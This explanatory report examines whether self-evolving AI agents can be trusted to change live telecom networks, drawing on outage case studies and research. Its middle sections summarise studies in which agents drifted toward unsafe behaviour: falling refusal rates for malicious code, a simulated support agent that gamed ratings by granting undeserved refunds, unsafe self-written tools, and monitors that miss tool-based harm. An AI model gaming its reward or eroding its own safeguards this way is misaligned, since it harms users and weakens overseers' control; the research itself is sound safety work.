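# Can self-evolving AI agents be trusted to reconfigure live infrastructure?

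## Self-evolving agents and how live networks are changed

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A telephone company might ask one to find out why calls keep dropping in a district. The agent can query a database, read the alarms, settle on a likely cause and send a command to a base station, though nobody scripted those steps. A self-evolving agent also changes its own prompts, memory, tools, code or model in response to experience, without a person making each change. Trust in such a system matters most on live infrastructure, which is a working network or plant where changes immediately affect users or equipment.

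For an agent, changing the network is different from changing itself. If it tilts an antenna to relieve a crowded cell, the effect is local and soon shows up in the measurements, and the agent is still the one that was tested. If it rewrites the script it uses to choose tilts, the network doesn't change immediately, but every later decision comes from a script that nobody has tested. One system can do both, because editing a file is much the same operation whether the file holds a router's settings or the agent's own instructions. Each kind of change can also lead to the other. For example, the agent might log how a tilt turned out, revise its script accordingly, and apply the new version to the next hundred cells.

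The timing of the evolution also matters. In design-time evolution, an AI searches for better code offline, and people decide whether to install the result. In run-time evolution, the system changes itself while it is in service, so people may never get a chance to refuse the change. Experiments with self-evolving agents have mostly used software tasks and simulations. The better evidence on live networks concerns ordinary changes made by people and conventional automation.

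### What there is to change in a mobile network

A phone connects by radio to a nearby site, which consists of antennas and the base station that drives them. Together the sites form the radio access network, or RAN. Transport links carry traffic from the RAN to the core, which checks who the subscriber is, sets up calls and data sessions, and passes data to the internet and other operators.

Engineers also divide a network by the kind of work it does. The data plane forwards traffic, the control plane determines which way the traffic goes, and the management plane is where staff configure, maintain and extend the network. Ericsson's *Industry perspective*, a 2026 paper that the Swedish equipment maker wrote with the Australian operator Telstra, points out that the data and control planes already run with a high degree of autonomy. Routers exchange information about available paths and recalculate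 them when a link fails, without anyone approving each recalculation. In the management plane, software may execute a change, but people still plan, design and decide on it.

Most of the proposals for AI agents concern this last plane. An agent there would change configurations, the settings that control how equipment behaves, such as routes, filters, radio power and antenna tilt. Ericsson concedes in a separate white paper, *Networks that reason and act*, that agents are a poor fit for the fastest control functions. A language model can take too long to respond when decisions must be made within milliseconds, and dedicated systems do that work better.

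The planes are less separate in practice than in design. At the Canadian operator Rogers in 2022, mobile and fixed-line services shared one core, and the network staff used to manage the equipment ran over it too. When the core failed, remote employees lost access to the routers they needed to repair, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' study for Canada's telecommunications regulator.

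### One change, from request to rollback

Suppose an engineer wants to make a small change to a filter on a router, a list of rules for which traffic and routing information may pass. The engineer opens a change ticket that records the equipment, the new settings, the reason for them and how to undo them. Reviewers compare the request with the baseline configuration, which is the recorded and authorised state of the system. A person or a formula then scores the risk, and the score determines how much testing and how many signatures the change needs.

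Operators test a risky change in a laboratory that imitates the production network. Some also try it on a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real system. An evaluator is whatever scores a proposed change, whether a test, a simulator or a measurement. A gate is a condition that the change must meet before it may proceed, whatever its other benefits. Passing a laboratory test or getting a manager's approval can be a gate.

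Engineers install changes during a maintenance window, a period set aside for such work, usually at night when few customers would notice a fault. A cautious team uses staged deployment, changing a small part of the network first and widening the change only if the measurements stay normal. Staff watch alarms, traffic and error logs. If something looks wrong, they perform a rollback, which returns the system to the version it ran before, ideally a last-known-good version kept ready. Some systems also have a fallback, a simpler, trusted mode that takes over when the main one fails or goes outside its limits.

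The Rogers outage shows how much depends on the risk score. Rogers staff made the change without an AI agent, but a conventional algorithm scored its risk. The company was upgrading its core network in seven phases and had initially rated the whole upgrade as high risk. Because the early phases went well, the algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to low, so the team did not need extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or laboratory testing. During that phase, staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter on the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core. The success of the earlier phases had no bearing on what deleting the filter would do. Routing information flooded the core routers, which had no overload limit, and they crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners judged that the low rating went against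 industry norms, under which a change to such a filter always calls for close scrutiny and a laboratory test.

Rollback was difficult because Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, and staff could not tell which one to reverse. They also lacked the error logs from the failed routers, and needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

Procedures like these are slow, and the telecommunications industry has a serious complaint about them. Ericsson and Telstra write that approval boards and change reviews take up skilled engineers' time, and that operators respond by changing as little as possible, buying spare capacity and leaving obsolete settings in place. The companies call this the fragility trap. They also attribute about 80 percent of major outages to human-induced change, citing a paper by the equipment maker Cisco and a report by the British regulator Ofcom. But where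 people design nearly all the changes, they will also cause nearly all the resulting failures, so the high share does not show that an agent making the same changes would cause fewer.

### Closed loops and the six levels of autonomy

In closed-loop automation, a system measures, decides, acts and then measures again to see whether the action worked. A thermostat does this with room temperature. In a network, software might detect that a cell is overloaded, shift some users to a neighbouring cell, and check the load afterwards.

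Ericsson and Telstra propose splitting the loop among four agents. A measurement agent gathers the relevant data, and an assurance agent works out the cause and likely impact of a problem. A third agent generates possible responses and selects the safest one that fits the operator's constraints. An actuation agent carries out the tasks, compares the result with the goal and reports back. The goal is an intent, a formal statement of the desired outcome, such as a maximum delay for a service. The system decides how to achieve it.

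A closed loop is self-evolving only if its measurements change how the system makes later decisions, not just what it decides. A thermostat is a closed loop, but it isn't self-evolving because it applies the same rule to every measurement.

The usual scale for this kind of automation comes from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) sets out six levels according to who performs five tasks: setting the intent, monitoring the network's condition, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

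| Level | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring | All five tasks |
| 1, assisted | Runs specific, repetitive subtasks set up in advance | Set goals, analyse and decide; share awareness and execution |
| 2, partial | Executes; runs closed loops for particular units under fixed rules | Set goals and decide; share awareness and analysis |
| 3, conditional | Monitors and executes; adjusts some parts of the network under programmable policies | Set goals; share analysis and decisions |
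| 4, high | Monitors, analyses, decides and executes across parts of the network, in selected scenarios | Share the setting of goals |
| 5, full | All five tasks, in all scenarios | None of the five |

3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, divides the work between people and systems in the same way at Levels 0 to 4, according to its table in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*.

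Operators' announcements often obscure the fact that Level 4 applies only to "selected scenarios". Assessors award the level to a single scenario, meaning one operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. For example, Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) reports that NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned a Level 4 validation with Ericsson in June 2026 for handling atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. Ericsson says an AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and generates and applies a fix, with automatic rollback and without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The validation does not cover the rest of NBN Co's network, and the phrase "standard operational flow" implies that people still handle unusual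 cases.

Level 4 also keeps some review within a scenario. TM Forum's target for fault management is to handle at least 90 percent of sub-scenarios automatically, with manual review for some of the faults that software could repair remotely.

TM Forum's definition of Level 4 mentions "continuous learning", and the association expects AI at that level to generate rules that the network uses to optimise itself. That comes close to run-time evolution. But the levels describe how people and machines divide the work, and none of the five tasks concerns whether the system has changed since the assessors examined it. A fixed agent could reach Level 4, and an agent that rewrote its own tools every night could hold the same rating, at least until the next assessment.

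### Where operators stood in late 2026

Most operators were between Levels 2 and 3. Telecoms Tech News reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, and that 81 percent of operators were aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030. In a TM Forum survey, only 21 percent of respondents rated their overall operations at Level 3 or higher, up from 19 percent a year earlier.

Deutsche Telekom has one of the clearest examples of an agent in service. Its RAN Guardian Agent, developed with Google Cloud, consists of several agents working in sequence. Anne Geelen describes three steps in the company's announcement. One agent scans public sources, including social media, for upcoming events in Germany and estimates their size and location. Another assesses whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic and recommends measures if they cannot. A third carries out the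 measures, for instance by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations. The company says work that used to take about an hour now takes a few minutes. Deutsche Telekom has used the system at large events and Christmas markets, according to RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom details AI strategy at MWC 2026*.

So the third agent does change a live network, though it is less clear whether it changes itself. It documents its actions and their outcomes "to continuously improve performance", but Geelen does not explain whether these records alter the agent's behaviour directly, which would be run-time evolution, or go to engineers who then update it.

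Deutsche Telekom has begun to roll out RAN Guardian to its subsidiaries, starting with the Czech Republic and Croatia, according to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR*. Its newer system, MINDR, is meant to cover the radio, transport and core networks together. The company says MINDR resolves problems before customers notice them, but gives no measured results with this claim.

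Deutsche Telekom is content to let its agents decide most actions, but a human team verifies and reviews what they do, according to a speaker named Hafez in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reported in October that the company would keep human approval for critical changes. That safeguard depends heavily on which changes are classified as critical. Rogers also had stricter rules for high-risk changes, but they did not apply on the night because the risk score was wrong.

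Telstra's work is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, Telstra (2026) announced a proof of concept with Red Hat, Dell and Cisco in a live telco cloud, the data-centre equipment on which network software runs. The system detected an unplanned hardware outage and moved critical network applications to healthy machines in minutes, a job that had previously taken hours. A single demonstration is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The action was also well bounded, because the system moved existing software and did not write any.

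The collaboration between Telstra and Ericsson is much more ambitious but has less to show so far. According to Ericsson, under their 2025 agreement the companies run a laboratory for experiments and a series of "Proof Points" to demonstrate the results. Their four-agent loop is a design within this programme. In November 2026, RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* still described systems that plan, validate and execute changes safely as a goal that operators were moving towards gradually. Operators are cautious because network teams are "held responsible for making sure that the network never goes down", as Sehgal says in TM Forum's *Telstra's autonomous network vision is built on ODA*.

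The French operator Orange has described a path for adopting agents more than an actual deployment. Philippe Ensarguet, its vice-president for cloud and software engineering, expects agents to assist people first, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and eventually coordinate operations across the whole network. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) also reports his condition that operators earn trust and prove business value at each stage. RAN Guardian has already reached the third stage, but only for one narrow job. Much of the industry is one stage behind. Pearce (2026) wrote in November, in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, that operators were deploying agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, while execution without human intervention remained the longer-term goal.

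The European standards body ETSI offers the most precise vocabulary for the choice that operators face. In a white paper for ETSI, Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues (2025), in *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks*, distinguish four arrangements, which they wrote for security settings such as firewall rules but which fit other configurations as well:

- The AI recommends, and a person approves every change.
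- The AI makes low-risk changes itself and passes significant ones to a person.
- The AI manages certain segments of the network, while critical infrastructure stays under direct human control.
- The AI acts alone, in highly specialised cases, with full audit trails and the means to roll back.

Deutsche Telekom's stated policy resembles the second. The fourth is rare at best. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from the handling of exceptions. Even so, Forbes and colleagues list changes to core, transport and internet-protocol networks, the category that included the Rogers upgrade, among the industry's 20 priority scenarios for Level 4. They add that regulation requires humans to validate the AI's decisions in many scenarios. That requirement leaves open whether reviewers can keep pace with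 the agents.

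## What has been shown: agents that rewrite their own tools and code

Several parts of an agent can change after deployment. The model is the neural network that generates the agent's text and decisions, and changing it means retraining. The prompt is the instructions that the model receives with every task. Memory holds notes from earlier tasks, and the agent looks some of them up when a new task resembles an old one. Tools are the programs the agent can call, including any it wrote. The workflow is the order of the steps, or the way several agents pass work to one another.

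Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe self-evolution as an update that repeats after every task:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ is all the agent's current parts, τ is the record of what it just did, and r is the feedback it received. The function f returns θ′, the parts the agent will use next time. Designers usually choose f to make the agent score better on its tasks, so an update can raise the score while doing damage that nobody is measuring.

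Engineers can read a changed prompt or script line by line, but not the billions of numbers in a retrained model. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now often leave the model unchanged and let the agent change the text and code around it, especially when they rent the model through an interface and cannot access its internals.

Design-time and run-time evolution can use much the same search methods, but bad ideas fail before deployment in the first and during operation in the second. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) describes a small prototype of the run-time kind. The agent starts in a simulated delivery world with a text description of its surroundings and a few basic commands. When it perceives something that it cannot interpret or use, a separate module writes new goals and new code for reaching them. The agent tries the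 code out in the same world, keeps what works and discards the rest. Robol and Giorgini report that the agent found workable goals, but that it had trouble carrying good behaviour forward and became less robust as the world grew more complex. Discarded attempts did no harm in the simulation, but on a live network each attempt would change somebody's service.

### An antenna optimiser that rebuilt itself in simulation

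The most detailed example from wireless networks dates from October 2025. *From Agentification to Self-Evolving Agentic AI for Wireless Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) simulated a base station serving three drones at 2.4 GHz. Its antenna had eight fixed elements in a line. The software could adjust only the strength and timing of the signal at each element, a technique called beamforming, which makes the waves add up in chosen directions. The researchers then replaced the fixed array with one whose elements could slide along the line, up to five wavelengths either way and never closer together than half a wavelength. The old optimiser could not choose positions, so the software needed rebuilding.

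A supervisor agent ran the rebuild by calling six others in turn. All of them were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different prompts:

- The data collection agent estimated the direction of each drone from radio measurements.
- The model selection agent chose a type of neural network for the new problem.
- The training agent trained it to set positions and weights together.
- The evaluation agent checked the result.
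- The deployment agent packaged it for use.
- The monitoring agent compared its performance with that of the fixed array and looked for drift as the drones moved.

The combined gain towards the drones rose from 8.056 to 11.105 decibels. Because decibels are logarithmic, this means roughly twice the power. The agents don't deserve all the credit, since an array that can choose its positions as well as its weights has more ways to do well, and any competent optimiser should beat the fixed version. A fairer benchmark would have been an engineer's own movable-antenna program, which the study doesn't include. People also decided to change the antenna and supplied extra tools for the new one. The agents did the software work that followed, which is still real engineering.

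In the monitoring phase, after the drones moved, a printed log shows the evolved system at 7.1930 decibels, while the fixed array would have achieved 7.8169. The monitoring agent computed a shortfall of 7.98 percent and recommended re-optimising. The supervisor sent the job back to data collection and then to model selection. Although the monitoring agent had just calculated that the fixed array would perform better, the log shows no step that returns to it while the new search runs. Returning to it might not have needed new hardware, because eight elements spaced half a wavelength apart take up only three and a half wavelengths, well within the movable range.

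Some of the percentages in the paper are also wrong or impossible to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues describe a later drop to 3.9847 decibels as 84.06 percent below the fixed baseline of 7.8169. The formula that gives 7.98 percent in their log puts the drop at 49.0 percent. They call the recovery to 11.105 a 29.00 percent improvement, but it is 179 percent above the degraded value and 42 percent above the baseline. Percentages of decibels mean little anyway because the scale is logarithmic, and a deficit of 3.83 decibels is about 59 percent less power. The initial gain still stands, but the later drop below the baseline contradicts the abstract, which describes the system as "consistently surpassing the fixed baseline".

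The study shows that language models could run a retraining pipeline from start to finish in a small simulated problem, with a model that was already well behind the leading ones by late 2026. It is a single case study and gives no failure rate for such rebuilds.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google has run AI-written code on real infrastructure for much longer. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs. Language models propose changes to a starting program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and a database stores promising versions for the next round to build on.

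One of its first uses was in Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors free, and those processors then sit idle because no further job fits. According to the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, the agent found a new rule for choosing among machines, starting from the rule already in use. For each candidate machine, let *c* be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

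−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and a higher score is better. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same pace.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free gets a score of −3, because the job would take half of each. A machine with 8 processors and 128 gigabytes free scores lower, about −4.9, because the job would take half its processors but only an eighth of its memory, and the rest of that memory might end up stranded.

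Google's engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator of their data centres, using historical records of jobs and capacity. They tested the best-scoring rule on recent records that the search had not used, then installed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it publicly in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

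This is a strong result, and much of its safety comes from evolving the rule at design time, so that it stopped changing before anyone installed it. The rule is also seven lines long, and Google preferred it to a neural network trained by trial and error partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. Most importantly, Borg first filters out machines that are unavailable or unable to run a job, and the evolved rule only ranks the rest. A poor rule would waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that can't run it.

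Google has since widened the use of AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, calls it a core component of the company's infrastructure and credits it with a 20 percent cut in the extra data written by Spanner, a Google database. The report also covers electricity grids, where operators need generator settings that meet demand without breaking the grid's physical limits. AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a neural network found such settings from 14 to over 88 percent. Google describes the potential to stabilise power grids as something demonstrated "in simulations". Google Cloud instructs customers to follow the same division of labour, in which they define the problem and a scoring function, let the agent search, and then deploy the resulting algorithm themselves.

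### LinkedIn's customer-support agent

LinkedIn's support system comes closer to run-time evolution because it keeps producing new versions of itself while it serves customers. Its prompts and its settings for retrieving help articles can change, but the language model and the snapshot of articles stay fixed during each round (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*).

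Each round begins with a set of candidate prompts. An evaluator made up of fixed rules and other language models scores the answers each prompt produces. The best prompts survive, and a language model combines pairs of them and makes small changes to produce the next generation. A prompt that breaks one of LinkedIn's business rules scores zero or is removed before selection, however good its answers are.

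A layer that follows fixed instructions sits between the customers and the evolving agent. It routes requests, handles errors and passes customers to human staff when the AI fails. In one incident, bad data got into a search index that would have taken hours to rebuild. The system redirected queries to a pool of known-safe content and recovered within minutes.

The optimisation typically runs once a week, and one cycle takes hours to days. A new version must pass offline checks and then a staged deployment, and the system can roll back to the previous version if a safeguard fails. The agent does not rewrite its prompt during a conversation or keep private memory between sessions. This is run-time evolution, but each change goes through a release process, and the gates that Wang and colleagues describe rely more on tests and measurements than on human sign-off.

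For two weeks, LinkedIn randomly assigned users to either the evolved system or the original. Across more than 88,000 conversations, the evolved system resolved 42.7 percent of product and technical questions without a human, compared with 33.7 percent for the original. For cancellations, it resolved 66.6 percent, compared with 61.9 percent. In a separate test with 356 decisions on each side, it sent 68.8 percent of customers to the right human queue, compared with 38.2 percent for the original, but it still got nearly a third wrong. Complaints, delays and moderation incidents did not increase.

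It is hard to tell how much of this came from evolution, because the trial tested several changes together. The original system had a handwritten prompt and a fixed way of retrieving articles, while the new one changed both and added the evaluator. Wang and colleagues did test prompt evolution alone, but offline and on only 30 examples, where the best prompt went from 20 correct answers to 22. The evaluator is another weak point. It agreed with human labels on 87 percent of a sample of 100 chats, so about one in eight of its judgements steered the evolution in a direction the reviewers would not have chosen.

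### Agents that became less safe as they evolved

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for self-evolution that leads to unintended harm. They tested for it in each part of an agent, mostly by comparing the agent's behaviour before and after it evolved.

In the memory test, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds, summarising useful strategies as it went. It was asked to write malicious code before and after. It refused 99.4 percent of these requests at first, and 54.4 percent when it could see its own strategies. The share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, so more than half of the requests it no longer refused still didn't produce that result.

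Another experiment shows how suddenly memory can go wrong. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, so an evaluation at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The agent then granted an undeserved refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

To test how safely agents create and reuse tools, the researchers gave them 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. The second required the same tool in a riskier setting, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 percent of the second tasks. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76 percent, but that is for the worst model, GPT-4o.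 Some failures came from flawed tools, and others from agents skipping a check when they used a sound tool. The experiment did not include agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it does not establish that reuse made the agents less safe. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects, the best model refused to turn the project into a tool in only 7.28 percent of cases.

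The workflow experiment matters most for anyone who plans to rely on human review. Shao and colleagues used a standard optimiser to improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds. The winning workflow generated three answers and picked the best one, which looks harmless to someone reading it. Yet the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a malicious request is usually more harmful.

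Retraining the model also lowered safety, even when the training data the agent generated contained nothing harmful. None of the remedies the researchers tried fully restored an agent's original safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. A warning about unsafe projects worked better, raising refusals from 7.28 to 69.0 percent, but it still let through nearly a third of the malicious code. The researchers also suggested scanning new tools automatically but did not test it.

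Models may often behave worse with long prompts, so prompt length alone could explain how such agents behaved. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the antenna study, tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks on the web and in a simulated household. The team then gave them harmful tasks, once with the retrieved experience and once with extra instructions of the same length in its place. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that each model carried out.

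| Model | Before evolving | With experience | With an equally long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length made little difference, so the content of the experience must be responsible. Successful records of harmless work all show agents getting something done, with no examples of stopping. Adding records of refusals helped, but it also led the agents to refuse harmless requests. In the household tests, harmful behaviour rose early and stayed high.

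### What later studies add about saved tools

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces individual procedures from the task that created them to the task where they did harm. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks only for the standard scripts. The agent retrieves the saved procedure and sends out that person's files too.

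The researchers ran 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, and wiped everything between tasks except the library of saved skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into later, harmless tasks. Half of the learning tasks were deliberately malicious, so the results apply more to an agent under attack than to one doing routine maintenance, but they do show that harm can continue after an attack ends. A filter that checked each skill when the agent saved it and again when the agent retrieved it cut the rate of harm in the later tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 percent.

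Das and colleagues tested whether agents could become unsafe without an attacker. They put agents in the role of a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, and medical and financial records. Ordinary requests for speed or completeness led the agents to update themselves, and later tasks tested whether those updates caused harm in a new setting. Each evolving agent had a twin that did not evolve. In the final set of tests, the evolved agents failed on safety in 43.9 percent of cases and the twins in none, but this comparison is heavily biased because the researchers searched for sequences in which the twin stayed safe. Counting every version of the tasks that the search tried gives a better comparison. Evolving agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent), and the twins failed in 833 (24 percent). Even this gap may be too wide, because the search revised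 tasks to bring out such a difference.

The evolved agents also completed more tasks in the final tests, 47.2 percent compared with 35.7 percent for their twins. An operator that switched evolution off would lose some of that gain.

Self-written tools and skills had the highest failure rate in the selected tests, at 55.8 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for changes to the agent's instructions and 37.1 percent for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked, when it should have hidden them by default. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. It stopped about 90 percent of the harmful outputs caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8 percent of those caused by tools and skills, because the reasoning can look sensible even when the program the agent is about to call is faulty.

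### What nobody has tested

No agent in these studies rewrote its own tools while controlling equipment that people were using. LinkedIn's system came closest, but it changes only how it answers questions.

Operators would also need to know more than the safety experiments measured. The experiments counted the harmful requests agents obeyed, the private data they exposed, and the insecure programs they reused. An agent that refuses every malicious request can still delete the wrong filter, as the Rogers staff did without ill intent. None of the experiments measured how often an agent's own change, meant to improve a working network, breaks it instead, or how long recovery would take if the agent had rewritten the tools needed for the repair.

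## Can results from software be carried over to live infrastructure?

Since nobody has measured how often an agent's own changes break a working network, the case for allowing self-evolving agents onto one has to extend what they have done in software. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents improve at a task when software can score every version they produce.
2. Infrastructure supplies such a score, through measurements and simulators.
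3. Operators can catch a bad version before it does serious harm.
4. Operators can undo whatever harm it does.

If all four premises hold, an operator could let an agent evolve on a live network much as researchers let one evolve on a set of coding problems. Good evidence supports the first premise. The other three are true of many network changes, perhaps most, but two recent outages, both resulting from changes made by people, show how badly they can fail.

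### Improvement follows the score

Google's scheduling rule and LinkedIn's support agent are the best evidence that automatic scoring works, because both gains held up in service. With automatic scoring, little is lost when an idea fails, so the search can try many bad ideas before finding a good one.

The objection is that a score can rise while something it doesn't measure gets worse. The simulated customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds was rated well. Defenders of the argument can reply that designers should add what is missing to the score, as LinkedIn did by giving zero to any prompt that broke a business rule. That works only for harms that somebody has thought of. The premise is then narrower, that agents improve at whatever the score covers, and an operator would need to know how to score everything its network is for.

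### What the measurements missed at Optus

The second premise may not hold even though networks produce plenty of measurements. On 18 September 2025, most calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed for about 14 hours across part of the network of Optus, a large mobile operator. Engineers at Optus and its contractor Nokia planned and made the change that caused the failure, without an AI agent.

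Kerry Schott conducted the official review for Optus's board, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, published a detailed account of it. Nokia was upgrading the software on a series of firewalls, which filter traffic. Engineers do not normally need to isolate the type of firewall at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia from traffic, but an Optus engineer decided to do so as a precaution. Isolation is safe only if the traffic is rerouted first. The change request did not clearly ask for rerouting, and Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include it. Three peer reviews missed the omission. Nokia also rated the change as having "no impact", so the change did not get a deeper engineering review, much as the Rogers upgrade had avoided one because of a low risk score.

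Engineers locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected through other gateways. Most emergency calls failed because each one needs a fresh registration, and the phone has to determine whether to try another gateway, another carrier or another radio technology. Of 605 emergency call attempts, 455 never connected, 84 connected by a different path within Optus, and 66 connected through the rival networks of Telstra or TPG.

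An alert went off within minutes, and Nokia's engineers attributed it to the planned work. When a second followed about half an hour later, Optus asked whether it was related to the firewall, but nobody investigated. Checks after the work showed the call failure rate rising, but the staff who ran them did not notice. Optus monitored Triple Zero calls as a national total, which hid the collapse in the affected states.

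Telstra, which runs the national emergency call service under a government contract, did not detect the outage either. Calls that never reach the service leave no record there, and iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra found no evidence of missed or failed calls.

People outside the network noticed the failure first. Five customers told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero, but call-centre staff, following a script, escalated none of the reports. The state ambulance service alerted Optus at 1:31 p.m. Optus then tested some calls, declared a major incident, and at 2:20 told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes.

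Police linked two deaths to the unconnected calls, according to The Nightly's (2026) account of Schott's review. Earlier counts were higher, with Chisholm giving three on behalf of the communications department in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, and an initial figure of four according to Information Age. These links don't establish that the people would have survived if their calls had connected. Chisholm also said Optus first told the department that at most 10 calls were affected, so the company did not know the size of the failure even after fixing it.

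The network produced the numbers needed to expose the fault, but Optus was watching the national total. Counting emergency calls by state would have exposed the fault much sooner, as would an automatic test call after every change. Neither is difficult, but engineers tend to add such checks after a failure has shown that they need them. Until then, an evolving agent learns from whatever measurements it has. An agent that judged itself by the national total could have recorded the Regency Park change as a success and saved the procedure to use on the next firewall.

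Before the outage, Optus had changed a timer to address a fault in some Google Pixel phones, which could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. Google told owners to install a newer version of Android, which resolved the problem, but Optus also cut the time a phone spends on one attempt from 600 seconds to 10 so that it would retry sooner. The change was sensible for that fault, but during the outage the shorter timer appears to have made phones less likely to switch successfully to another carrier. An agent evaluated only on reconnection times for those phones would have had good reason to make the same change.

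Simulators are limited in a different way because they can test only the network they represent. Telstra had an outage in mid-2026 after maintenance on a timekeeping device reset its date to 2006. The certificates that equipment uses to prove its identity then failed across the network, and the disruption extended to Triple Zero calls. techpartner.news' *ACMA takes Optus Mobile to court over 2025 Triple Zero outage* reports that Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, named an undocumented design change and a missed software update as the likely causes. A digital twin built from Telstra's documents would have lacked the undocumented change. Google's simulator accurately predicted the effect of its scheduling rule, but it had to model only one kind of decision.

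### How fast a fault can travel

In a software experiment, a bad version usually fails without affecting other systems. On a network, equipment reacts to other equipment, so a fault in one place can cause much larger problems elsewhere. Operators can contain a bad version only if they find it before its effects spread.

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 pm Eastern time. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded the telecommunications network that air traffic controllers rely on. The excess traffic disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centres that handle traffic between airports, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). It came from a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas, where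 the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network settled once L3Harris blocked both sites. No AI agent is reported to have caused the failure, and the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

The official explanation is still provisional. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation" of the router, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). A technician had tried and failed to install it on 21 October. When he came back on 13 November, he did not know about a fault in the main fibre line, which kept the router from configuring properly. He forced the change through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

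The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, gave a Senate panel a slightly different account the next day. He said that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a "loop of data", and that its technicians at the site were not equipped to monitor for problems, as ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) reports. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor, including its testing before deployment, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

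L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says years of testing had not revealed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose device L3Harris installed, insists that the device worked exactly as configured. Burke (2026) reports both positions in *L3Harris Technologies*.

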